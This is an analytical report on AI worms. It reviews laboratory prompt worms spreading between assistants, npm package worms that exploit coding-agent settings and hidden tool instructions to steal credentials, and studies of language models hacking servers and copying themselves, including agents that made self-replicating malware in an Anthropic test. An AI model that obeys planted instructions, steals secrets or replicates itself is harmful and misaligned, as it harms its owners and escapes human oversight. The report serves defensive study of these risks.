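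In the main experiments, infected assistants also used an online service, run by the attacker, that restored the text in each new document. Without the service, the text lost content at every hop. The researchers argue that the assistants still do the essential copying, because each one has to remember the goal and write it into a draft before the service can restore anything. That argument is reasonable, but the results in the table are for a worm that depends on the attacker's service staying online.

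Finding an attack that worked on Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers also tried Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of attacks were reaching a second assistant. Luna had looked about as resistant at a comparable stage, so the researchers conclude that stronger models make an attack more expensive to find, but not impossible. One success and one unfinished search are limited evidence for a trend. Still, an attacker would pay this cost only once, however many agents the worm infected.

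### Evidence that newer models resist

Papadopoulos and colleagues report more reassuring results. They had six coding agents work on a shared software project, with one agent set up in advance to promote an idea to the others, such as whale conservation or the dominance of AI over humans. They counted an agent as infected if its notes at the end clearly argued for the idea.

The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not at all among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread much more widely, including among models where the harmful ones did not. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave almost complete protection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

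In another version of the experiment, the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which would have to pass the idea on to the rest. The idea usually got no further than that second agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found much longer chains, but its researchers had kept searching until they had an attack that survived a second hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues used ideas they had developed in a group where the infected agent could reach everyone directly. So some of the difference between the two results comes from how hard each team had worked on the second hop.

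The short warning may not work as well against other attacks either. In *AgentWorm*'s defense tests, even the strictest written rules only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. A warning is probably more effective against an attack that requires the agent to adopt a strange new cause than against one that looks like a routine set-up instruction.

Models can also be more likely to continue harmful work already in progress than to carry out a direct request for it. Wu and colleagues gave agents unfinished tasks in which an earlier agent appeared to have started something prohibited. Across 20 scenarios, the four model set-ups they tested caused harm 40 to 95% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks. They also caused harm more often than when given the same harmful request directly. The researchers inserted the earlier work themselves, so the experiment measures how agents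 respond to it but doesn't show harmful behaviour spreading between agents.

OpenAI found self-spreading text in its own models while training GPT-5.6 in June 2026. It had given GPT-Red, its automated attacker, the extra goal of getting an agent to repeat the attack where others could read it. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), attacks that arrived by email and in files succeeded against a model based on GPT-5.4-mini. The larger GPT-5.5 passed on a more elaborate attack through the workplace chat service Slack.

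OpenAI had seen no such attack outside its training environments. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, quotes the company as saying that it published the finding because this type of attack was new. Morris II was an earlier attack of this type, but no developer had previously reported one in its own recent models. CBINEWS describes individual examples and gives no success rates, so the examples show that the attack is possible but not how easily it would spread.

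### How far the laboratory results reach

*AgentWorm* used the real OpenClaw program in an artificial environment. All the agents ran on one computer, but they had separate settings and shared no files, which makes this less of a problem. A more serious problem is that their messages traveled through a simulated channel with little other traffic, which probably raised the success rate.

Other choices could have made the success rate too low. The researchers used fixed attack templates and did not test how much the wording mattered. Attacks tuned to a particular target usually do better. The models tested were those available in March 2026. Results for Luna and for the models in *Mind Viruses* suggest that newer or better-defended models would resist more often, but no experiment has tested the same worm in the same trials on both groups.

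*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to an independent replication of *AgentWorm*. A different team, using the same agent program with other models and another attack, also got text to spread over several hops. This makes it unlikely that *AgentWorm*'s main finding is an accident of its set-up, although the two papers' percentages are not comparable. *AgentWorm* describes previous attacks as limited to a single hop, but Cohen and colleagues had already measured how Morris II performed over several.

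Developers have said little in public about the specific attacks. OpenClaw's developers were told of the *AgentWorm* findings before the paper was submitted, but the paper records no reply. Cohen and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and had not heard back when they published. OpenAI's clearest response concerns its own discovery. Cross reports that the company will train future models to resist self-copying text.

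The largest of the 2026 experiments had 30 assistants, about a ten-thousandth of the number needed for an outbreak comparable to Code Red. The experiments are a fairly good test of how a prompt spreads from one agent to the next, but they provide much less evidence about how often independently owned agents would come into contact, or how many different set-ups one piece of text could hijack.

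## What has already happened outside the laboratory?

So far, the real worms that involved AI agents have been package worms. They spread as ordinary code from one software developer to another, and agents have had a secondary role.

### Shai-Hulud and SANDWORM_MODE

Most of these worms began in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Developers who publish there often save their credentials on their own computers or in the automated systems that build and release their software. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began stealing these credentials. It used them to infect its victims' own packages and also posted them publicly on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2025) reported on 16 September that the worm had infected at least 187 packages, including, for a short time, some from the security company CrowdStrike.

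A week later the count had passed 500, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

A second wave followed in November. npm was about to cancel an older type of publishing credential on 9 December, and Eriksen, in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, suggests that the attacker wanted to strike once more before the deadline. Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* counts 425 infected packages and more than 19,000 public repositories (the project folders in which developers keep their code) containing stolen credentials. The worm sometimes failed to include its main file in the packages it infected, which limited the damage. A programming mistake had also held back the first version of Code Red.

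SANDWORM_MODE, which the security company Socket found in February 2026, was much smaller but made more use of AI tools. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports that the attacker uploaded 19 packages under two aliases. The packages had names close to those of well-known ones, so that developers would install them by mistake. Some imitated tools for Claude Code and OpenClaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*. Once installed, the worm gave the developer's AI assistants a set of extra tools with harmless names. CyberInsider reports that hidden instructions in these tools told the assistants to collect passwords and keys without informing the user.

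SANDWORM_MODE used prompt injection, which makes it more like the laboratory attacks than any of the other package worms. But the injection only helped with the theft. The worm spread using stolen npm and GitHub credentials, as its predecessors did, and could have done so even if every assistant had ignored the hidden instructions. The attacker uploaded all 19 packages, so their number doesn't show how far the worm spread before npm and GitHub removed the packages.

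### Mini Shai-Hulud

Several more worms appeared in the spring of 2026. On 22 April, a malicious package disguised as a tool from the password manager Bitwarden began to infect every package its victims could publish. Another worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared a week later in four packages for developers who work with SAP's business software. According to Unit 42, the two have so much in common that either the same people wrote both or one attacker reused the other's tools.

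Those waves began with stolen credentials. On 11 May, a group called TeamPCP started another by combining three weaknesses in the automated system that builds and releases TanStack, a popular collection of components for web applications. Within six minutes, the group had published 84 malicious releases across 42 TanStack packages. The worm then spread through stolen credentials, as before. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 169 infected npm packages, along with some in the Python registry. The new victims included Mistral AI, a French AI developer, whose official JavaScript library carried the worm.

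The TanStack packages also had valid certificates of origin, which record the system that built a package. The certificates were accurate, because the attackers had tampered with TanStack's own build system, which then built the packages. A developer who checked the certificate before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The 11 May version also kept checking whether the stolen GitHub credential still worked. If someone had cancelled it, which is the obvious first step in cleaning up, this version deleted the user's files.

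On 12 May, Mini Shai-Hulud's source code appeared on GitHub and stayed there long enough for others to copy it. Copycats followed, as they had after Mirai's author released that worm's code in 2016. One variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, infected at least 32 packages from the software company Red Hat on 1 June. Within a week, GitHub had disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that Miasma had used previously compromised credentials to plant malware there that targeted AI coding agents.

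Package worms can now also spread across registries. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one that publishes itself to the registries for JavaScript, Ruby and Python.

### How large was ChainDrop?

ChainDrop, a descendant of the same family, infected some of the most widely used packages in npm on 4 August 2026. The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the developer who maintains keyv, a small component for storing data. Likhith (2026) reports in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, that the malicious version of keyv came out at 09:35 UTC and that 444 packages were infected by 13:20. The attacker had published 11 of them through the maintainer's release systems, and Likhith attributes the other 433 to the worm.

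Other reports gave anything from 384 packages to more than 1,300. The highest figure, in the headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, is actually the number of versions. Each release of a package is a separate version, and ChainDrop infected dozens of versions of some packages. The article itself quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages across 1,381 versions. The Singapore government's cybersecurity agency, CSA, correctly refers to over 1,300 versions in its advisory, *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*.

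Aikido's figure of 868 packages is also about double most other counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* cites Aikido but puts the number at more than 430. Corgea (2026), a security vendor that compared the published counts, gives Aikido's figure as at least 444, with the number of versions unchanged. Since 868 is exactly twice 434, Aikido may at first have counted each package twice. GitGuardian (2026) repeats a figure of "more than 800", which probably has the same origin.

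Corgea also lists counts by two other security companies, Endor Labs and SafeDep. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* and Integrity360 give later totals.

| Counted by | Packages | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, 4 August | 384 | 1,136 |
| StepSecurity, 4 August | 444 | 2,212 |
| Aikido, as Corgea gives it | At least 444 | 1,381 |
| SafeDep | 444 | 2,234 |
| Sonatype | Not given | 2,225 |
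| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 |

The best estimate is therefore about 450 packages and 2,250 versions. The lower version counts probably come from lists that researchers compiled while the worm was still publishing.

Even the correct number of packages is much larger than the number of victims. npm lets publishers group their packages under a shared name, and six of these groups contained 385 of the 433 packages in the second wave. ServiceTitan, which makes software for tradespeople, had 141. Microsoft explains that one stolen credential is enough to infect everything its owner can publish. Likhith counts only a little over a dozen affected organisations. Similarly, in the wave of 19 May, attackers took over one maintainer's account and published malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

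The number of affected organisations grew from one to about 14 in three and three-quarter hours, doubling roughly once an hour. That is slower than Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and a little faster than Mirai. But the worm may not have passed from victim to victim at that rate. Sonatype cites Microsoft's finding that the infected packages followed a consistent pattern, which suggests that one attacker was using several stolen credentials. If the attacker had some of these credentials before 4 August, part of the growth came from separate starting points. The first package in the second wave appeared three minutes after keyv, which is possible for an automatic worm but would also fit an attacker working from a prepared list.

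### Downloads and infected machines

Many reports mention that the packages ChainDrop infected are downloaded two billion times a month. This is the normal traffic for all versions of the packages, nearly all of them harmless. Three packages (keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache) account for almost all of it, with about 450 million downloads a week between them. Automated build systems fetch the same packages repeatedly, and each fetch counts as a download. Flat-cache and file-entry-cache are both part of ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, so installing ESLint once can add at least two downloads to the total.

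The malicious version of keyv was the current one for about 100 minutes. At the usual rate of 154 million downloads a week, computers would download keyv about 1.5 million times in that period. Most would still get an older version, because many projects fix the version they use or accept only minor updates, and this release jumped from version 5 to version 6. The number of malicious downloads was probably well below 1.5 million, and the number of different machines was lower still.

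Not every malicious download led to an infection. The worm normally started through a script that ran during installation, and the newest version of npm blocks such scripts unless the user approves them.

Confirmed infections are far fewer. Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in ten environments and found 453 public repositories, across five GitHub accounts, that matched the way the worm stored stolen data. Both figures are lower limits, because an environment can contain many machines, Unit 42 would mainly see its own customers, and the worm used GitHub only when it could not send data to the attacker's server. The published analyses don't give a total for infected machines. The evidence is consistent with thousands but doesn't suggest hundreds of thousands.

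GitHub, which owns npm, says the past year's attacks quickly spread malware to "hundreds of open source projects", which is a fair summary of their size. The malware spread without anyone having to attack each victim by hand, and faster than most defenders could respond, but as far as anyone can tell it reached far fewer victims than Code Red did.

### What part did agents play?

The later worms used coding agents to persist. When a developer opens a project, programs such as Claude Code and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code read a settings file from the project folder, and this file can name a command to run at startup. Mini Shai-Hulud added Claude Code settings to its victims' repositories in April, and ChainDrop added settings for both programs in August. A developer who had never installed an infected package could then catch the worm by opening a colleague's infected project. Microsoft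 therefore describes the settings as both a means of persistence and a second route of infection.

In this step, the software around the language model runs the command without any decision by the model, much as Windows once ran programs from a USB stick automatically. A model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore not prevent it. In ChainDrop's case, the agent may have contributed nothing. Likhith describes both the Claude Code and Visual Studio Code routes as working, but Unit 42 found that only the Visual Studio Code route led to the worm itself in the version it analysed.

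Agents also hold credentials worth stealing, because they need access to their owners' accounts to do their work. GitGuardian compared ChainDrop with the version of Mini Shai-Hulud that its creators had released, and found that ChainDrop searched 469 places on a computer for secrets, up from 189 in the earlier worm. Many of the new places had nothing to do with AI, but they included files belonging to OpenClaw, Hermes, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. An attacker who obtains an agent's keys may be able to use its owner's accounts without hijacking the agent.

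In both April and May, the attackers also disguised their code changes as an agent's work by submitting them under Claude's name. Coding agents now make so many routine changes that one more might not attract attention.

In a more direct case, investigated by Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, an attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant and stole GitHub credentials. The attacker then spread the Shai-Hulud worm across about 100 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026). Hijacking a single agent can therefore start a worm outbreak, although this worm spread as code once it was released. Because an attacker can take over a session without prompt injection, the case is not good evidence about how well models resist it.

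### testmetest and PolinRider

testmetest, which came to light in October 2026, relied more heavily on coding agents to start its code. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German news report, summarises an analysis by the security company JFrog. Attackers had planted malware in 42 GitHub repositories that belonged to 11 real owners. It could start when a developer opened one of these projects in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor or Visual Studio Code. Whether the developer saw a warning first depended on the program and its settings.

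The other routes on the list needed only a command in a settings file, but for Cursor the attackers also added a project rule, a written instruction for the agent's model. This brings testmetest a little closer to a prompt worm than ChainDrop was.

The campaign also used 25 package names in npm, 15 of which had versions known to be malicious. When the security company SafeDep first reported on the packages on 21 and 22 October, the campaign looked like a trial run without victims. JFrog then found hijacked accounts going back to July, and signs that a script had altered many repositories at once in late September. Attackers working through a list of stolen accounts may therefore have caused part of the spread. The number of infected developers is unknown, partly because JFrog could not decrypt the 27 data files the attackers left behind.

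*Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) compares testmetest with Gheist, another October campaign. Both campaigns used stolen developer credentials, which had also been the main way the earlier worms spread.

In November, The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) described a campaign with a much higher count. Developers can pick up malware from a poisoned repository, as web users did from infected pages in the era of drive-by downloads. An attacker with a script and enough stolen accounts could poison thousands of repositories without a worm, so the number alone is not proof that PolinRider's malware copied itself.

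| Date | Worm | Known extent | What carried the spread | Part played by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | Over 500 packages | Stolen credentials | None known |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud, second wave | 425 packages | Stolen credentials | None known |
| February 2026 | SANDWORM_MODE | 19 packages uploaded by the attacker | Stolen credentials | Told to collect secrets |
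| April 2026 | Bitwarden imitation, then Mini Shai-Hulud | 5 npm packages at the start | Stolen credentials | Persistence, disguise |
| May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 169 packages, then 323 | Flaws in a release system, then stolen credentials | Persistence, disguise |
| June 2026 | Miasma | At least 32 packages, 73 repositories disabled | Stolen credentials | Target of planted malware |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | About 450 packages | Stolen credentials | Persistence, source of secrets |
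| October 2026 | testmetest | 42 repositories, 15 malicious packages | Stolen credentials | Starting the malware |

### Attacks on agent platforms

Other attackers have targeted agents and their platforms directly. OpenClaw users can give their agents new abilities by installing extensions, called skills, from a community marketplace. In early February 2026, Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. Nearly all came from a single campaign that told users to install another program, which stole their passwords.

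These skills were not a worm, because they did not copy themselves and each victim had to install one. But marketplace extensions were the most successful route in *AgentWorm*'s laboratory trials, where the researchers had put the malicious extensions in place beforehand. Koi Security's finding suggests that getting one into the real marketplace was easy at the time.

OpenClaw also had a flaw much like those behind drive-by downloads. An attacker could take control of an agent if its owner opened a malicious link. The developers fixed the flaw at the end of January. It was an ordinary programming mistake, so one update could remove it. Attackers could also get in through control panels that owners had left open to the internet.

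Moltbook, the social network for agents, could have exposed many more agents to attack at once. Wiz, a cloud security company, found in early February that the site had left its database open. Outsiders could read the access keys of about 1.5 million registered agents and change existing posts. An attacker could have edited popular posts to give the same instructions to every agent that read them, without needing a worm. Moltbook's operator secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

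The same database showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. If each owner counts as at most one victim, the number of potential victims was about a hundredth of the number of agents Moltbook advertised.

In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an agent that takes over AI models exposed on the internet. It is more like an AI-driven worm than a prompt worm, because it targets models that strangers can reach directly rather than agents that read their owners' mail.

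Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had left thousands of notes for one another on a wiki. Nobody was attacking the agents, but agents that read and write the same pages already have the kind of channel a prompt worm would need to spread.

### Has a prompt worm spread in the wild?

No prompt worm has been publicly confirmed to have spread between different owners' agents. The package worms spread as code, even when they used agents. The malicious skills reached their victims one installation at a time. OpenAI reported self-spreading text in its own models in the summer of 2026, but it had seen no such attack outside its training environments.

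It is harder to say how much this absence proves, but there has almost certainly been no prompt worm on the scale of Code Red. An outbreak that large would be difficult to miss, because the companies that run consumer agents can see what their models read and write, and hundreds of thousands of unexpected messages from agents would lead to complaints.

A prompt worm could have infected a few hundred self-hosted agents and then faded, as the text did in *AgentWorm*'s direct-message chains, without anyone recognising it as a worm. The first public warning about ChainDrop came within 45 minutes of the malicious keyv release because npm is public and many security companies watch it constantly. Agents mostly exchange text in private emails and chats, where outsiders can't watch for patterns. Even in public repositories, testmetest's hijacked accounts went unreported for about three months.

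The lack of a known prompt worm could mean that real agents are harder to infect than laboratory ones, or that attackers haven't needed such a worm. The people behind the package worms wanted credentials, which code can steal reliably because it runs the same way every time. They had access to developers' agents and could have written instructions for the model, but they mostly used settings that run a command. This suggests they trusted code more than prompts, at least for the part of the attack that had to work on every victim.

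This preference may not last. GitGuardian reports that attackers have already changed their methods in response to new defenses, for example by publishing through projects' legitimate release systems. If npm's restrictions on installation scripts make the usual route less effective, and if agent programs stop running commands from unfamiliar projects, written instructions will become more attractive. SANDWORM_MODE and testmetest's rule for Cursor show that some attackers are already trying them.

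The package worms are also evidence about motive. While ordinary computers have had no large worm since 2017, software developers faced about ten waves in the 14 months from September 2025. Several came from the same group or reused the same code, so they were not ten independent decisions to release a worm. Still, some people now regularly write self-spreading malware, release it with little apparent fear of the consequences, and study how coding agents work.

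## Is malware run by an AI model the nearer danger?

An attacker doesn't have to hijack anyone's agent to cause a mass outbreak, because an AI-driven worm could spread through ordinary computers whose owners never use AI. Three research teams tested this in 2026, and all three got software run by a language model to spread between laboratory machines with deliberately weak security.

### Fifteen runs on a network of 33 machines

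The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. Its 33 targets were virtual machines that imitated servers, office computers and small devices such as cameras. In an average seven-day run, it found 31.3 of the weaknesses the researchers had planted, took full control of 23.1 machines and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. (The paper describes 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but the correct share is 70%. The higher figure comes from dividing by the 31.3 weaknesses found.)

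Individual attacks often failed. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code it wrote. Once it controlled a machine, it copied itself there 88% of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%, which is worrying but still low. He used an exploitation rate of about 53%, from averages that give every machine equal weight. Using 44% instead gives about 32%.

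The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept retrying the difficult machines. They could fail repeatedly without being caught because nobody was watching. On a defended network, each failed attempt would give somebody another chance to notice the worm.

Three machines had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. Given public information about these weaknesses, the worm took control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could outpace patching at many organisations. That seems right for organisations that take weeks to patch, although the worm applied published instructions and did not discover anything new.

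Stolen computing power is central to the paper's argument, but the main runs didn't fully test it because the language model ran on a shared pool of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) that the researchers supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up the model and a new copy of itself on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts. This shows that it can supply its own computing power, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with one suitable machine might spread more slowly than theirs did.

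Even with the shared pool, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, and the number of infected machines at first rose in roughly a straight line. If the worm kept adding 3.3 machines a day, it would need about 300 years to match Code Red's 359,000 victims. If infections had instead doubled steadily over the same five days and kept doubling at that rate, it would need a little over three weeks. A network of 33 machines is too small to show which estimate is closer for a larger network.

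### Copying a model from server to server

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a narrower task. Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told each model to break into a server and install a complete working language model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

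| Model carrying out the attack | Success when it did not refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 16 of 59 |

Only nine months separate Claude Opus 4 from Opus 4.6. But the Claude and GPT models installed the larger Qwen model rather than copying themselves, because they have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Their results therefore show how well a strong model can do the work, while the Qwen models are ones an attacker could use without depending on an AI company. Refusals by an open-weight model like Qwen offer little protection, because an attacker can remove them by training the model further.

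Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make the next copy. Starting from a single prompt in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. So a chain is possible, but most attempts would not complete one. If each copy independently had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each server had a different weakness, so the decline may not mean that the copies were less capable.

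Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, far less time than the worm of Guan and colleagues needed. The targets were also much easier, because each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the prompt named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they did not test this.

Palisade also built a public simulator. According to The Decoder, it extrapolates what would happen if models could spread as well in the real world as they did in Palisade's tests. Live in the Future gives the simulator's upper bound as 13,000 copies in twelve hours, though Palisade does not present this as a forecast. Reaching that total would require the number of copies to double about every 53 minutes, so nearly every copy would have to find another vulnerable GPU server almost immediately.

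### Television boxes instead of data centers

Cheap household devices are far more common than GPU servers, and owners rarely maintain them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether such devices could support a worm of this kind. A model with 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication, but made mistakes when combining them.

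GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process. It reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. For example, one way into the devices needed no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound.

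Models small enough for cheap devices therefore couldn't yet complete the job, though a larger one could. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models that can replicate themselves might follow soon after, but as of October the researchers wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

They expect the number of infected devices to double in days, not minutes. Slow hardware may explain this. In the test Saxton describes, fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, together ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second. Guan and colleagues' worm had to call its model hundreds of times for each target. If an attack took 200 calls of 300 tokens each, the fifteen boxes would need almost two days for one target.

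Slow growth can still produce a large outbreak. An infection that started on one device and doubled every three days would match Mirai's peak of 600,000 devices in about two months, if it could reach enough vulnerable ones. Owners might not notice it in that time.

### Would a model do this without being told to?

The Palisade results measure whether models can replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests found no spontaneous attempts.

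In an August 2026 test by Anthropic, agents with conflicting tasks made self-replicating malware. The result is a reason to watch for worms that no criminal ordered, but it doesn't show how far such a worm would spread on real networks.

### What outside experts doubt

Guan and colleagues consider AI-driven worms a new kind of threat because patching a few flaws would not stop them and no AI company could switch them off. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. Lie was not directly involved but is thanked in the paper for feedback.

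One patch would not be enough to stop this worm, but it would find far fewer weaknesses to exploit on a well-maintained network. It exploited known flaws, weak passwords and common configuration mistakes, and every machine on the test network had at least one, so it never had to search a network where most machines were secure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary measures such as patching, dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen credentials still block its routes.

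An AI-driven worm on an open-weight model is harder to stop centrally than an attack on agents that one company hosts, because no company can switch it off. But that was also true of Code Red and Slammer, so an AI-driven worm is no harder to stop centrally than worms defenders have already faced.

Other doubts concern the test conditions. Guan and colleagues used no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, criticised the Palisade test environments as too soft. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, is more worried that people may become unable to shut down a self-replicating AI. These views are compatible, because O'Reilly is questioning how well present models would do against real defenses, while Ladish is warning about where the trend leads.

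Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also point to the size of the model files and the suspicious traffic they would cause. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies routinely move files this large, and that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The point about file transfers applies mainly to networks that already do AI work. An office should notice much more easily if one of its servers suddenly receives 119 gigabytes and starts running a GPU at full load.

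Guan and colleagues' worm was also easy to spot, because it left consistent traces and the researchers had deliberately left out concealment. They warn that a real attacker might add it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed.

It is also unclear whether criminals need such a worm. The experts interviewed by Live Science were more concerned about people using agents to automate known hacking methods. Guan and colleagues cite a similar case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work, but people still stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Maor, a security expert quoted by Raconteur, had not yet seen criminals use self-replicating malware that runs unsupervised, but said they were working towards it. The agent that Symantec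 reported in October, which takes over AI models exposed on the internet, may be an early step towards such malware.

### Comparison with hijacking agents

| | Prompt worm | AI-driven worm using GPUs | AI-driven worm on cheap devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible victims | Agents that read outside text and can pass it on | Computers with a weakness the model can exploit | Poorly secured household devices |
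| Largest test described here | 30 assistants | 33 machines | 8 simulated devices |
| Speed | Limited by how often agents read messages | Half the network in about five days | Expected to double in days |
| Who could stop it | The agents' makers and model providers, or individual owners | Owners of the affected networks | Device owners and internet providers |

An AI-driven worm has the larger pool of possible victims. A worm that can exploit many kinds of weakness would not be confined to one company's product, as Slammer and Witty were. It does need hardware that can run its model. The model used by Guan and colleagues needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and they estimate that 15 to 20 million data center GPUs shipped in four years, most of them with enough memory. Many of these are presumably in well-guarded data centers, but the worm doesn't need one on every victim. Tom Vazdar,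 a professor of AI and cybersecurity, told Live Science that captured GPU machines could do the reasoning for copies on cameras and other weak devices.

A prompt worm could spread much faster than an AI-driven worm because its text is short, the victim's own model follows its instructions, and a single reading may be enough to infect an agent. The AI-driven worm has to study each machine and often fails several times before it gets in. An attacker who mainly wants speed might therefore prefer to use AI once to write a conventional worm, which is the danger GovAI's risk model covers.

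A prompt worm would be easier to stop than malware run by an AI model, at least among consumer agents, which their makers control centrally. But if the worm spread among self-hosted agents whose owners also run open-weight models on their own machines, no company could end either kind of outbreak.

The AI-driven worm is probably the nearer danger for an organisation with many neglected computers, because in repeated trials it took over most of a network of such machines. It is less clear which kind of worm would reach hundreds of thousands of victims first. The AI-driven worm has more potential victims but needs time to attack each one. A prompt worm could spread quickly, but only if someone finds text that works on many different agents.

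An attack on agents could also help an AI-driven worm. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use stolen keys to commercial AI services, but they warn that a future worm could, and mention an OpenClaw flaw that exposed such credentials. With these keys, a worm could use stronger models than it could run on captured machines, but it would then depend on AI companies, which could cancel the keys.

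## How quickly could defenders stop an outbreak?

### How earlier outbreaks ended

Code Red's first outbreak ended because its author had programmed the worm to stop looking for victims at midnight on 19 July 2001 and then flood the White House website with traffic. Patching had done little to stop it by then. According to Moore and colleagues, the worm's probes came so often that day that many machines caught it while their owners were installing the patch. By 14 August, 81% of the infected machines at .edu addresses (mostly American universities) had the patch, compared with 56% at .com addresses and 13% of those in China.

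Network operators began filtering Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) describes many hours of instability that lasted until more networks had filters and owners had taken infected machines offline. Moore and colleagues point out that filtering was unusually easy because Slammer used a channel that few other programs needed. If the worm had traveled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself.

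MySpace took about 22 hours to stop the Samy worm. Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* dates the release to just after midnight on 4 October 2005. Thirteen hours later, the worm's author, Samy Kamkar, had about 2,500 new friends and 6,400 waiting requests. *How to get 1 million MySpace friends* puts the millionth request at about 9:30 that evening, and MySpace went offline less than an hour later. The company noticed the worm late, and if it had acted around 1 p.m., there would have been fewer than 9,000 victims.

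Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry by accident. The outbreak began at about 08:00 UTC, according to his account, MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). That afternoon, he saw that the worm tried to contact a domain nobody owned, and he registered it to count victims. The worm shut down whenever the domain responded, so registering it stopped new infections between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the start. Hutchins warned that attackers could remove the check and try again. By 15 May, a version with a different domain was circulating, and Check Point Research registered that domain too.

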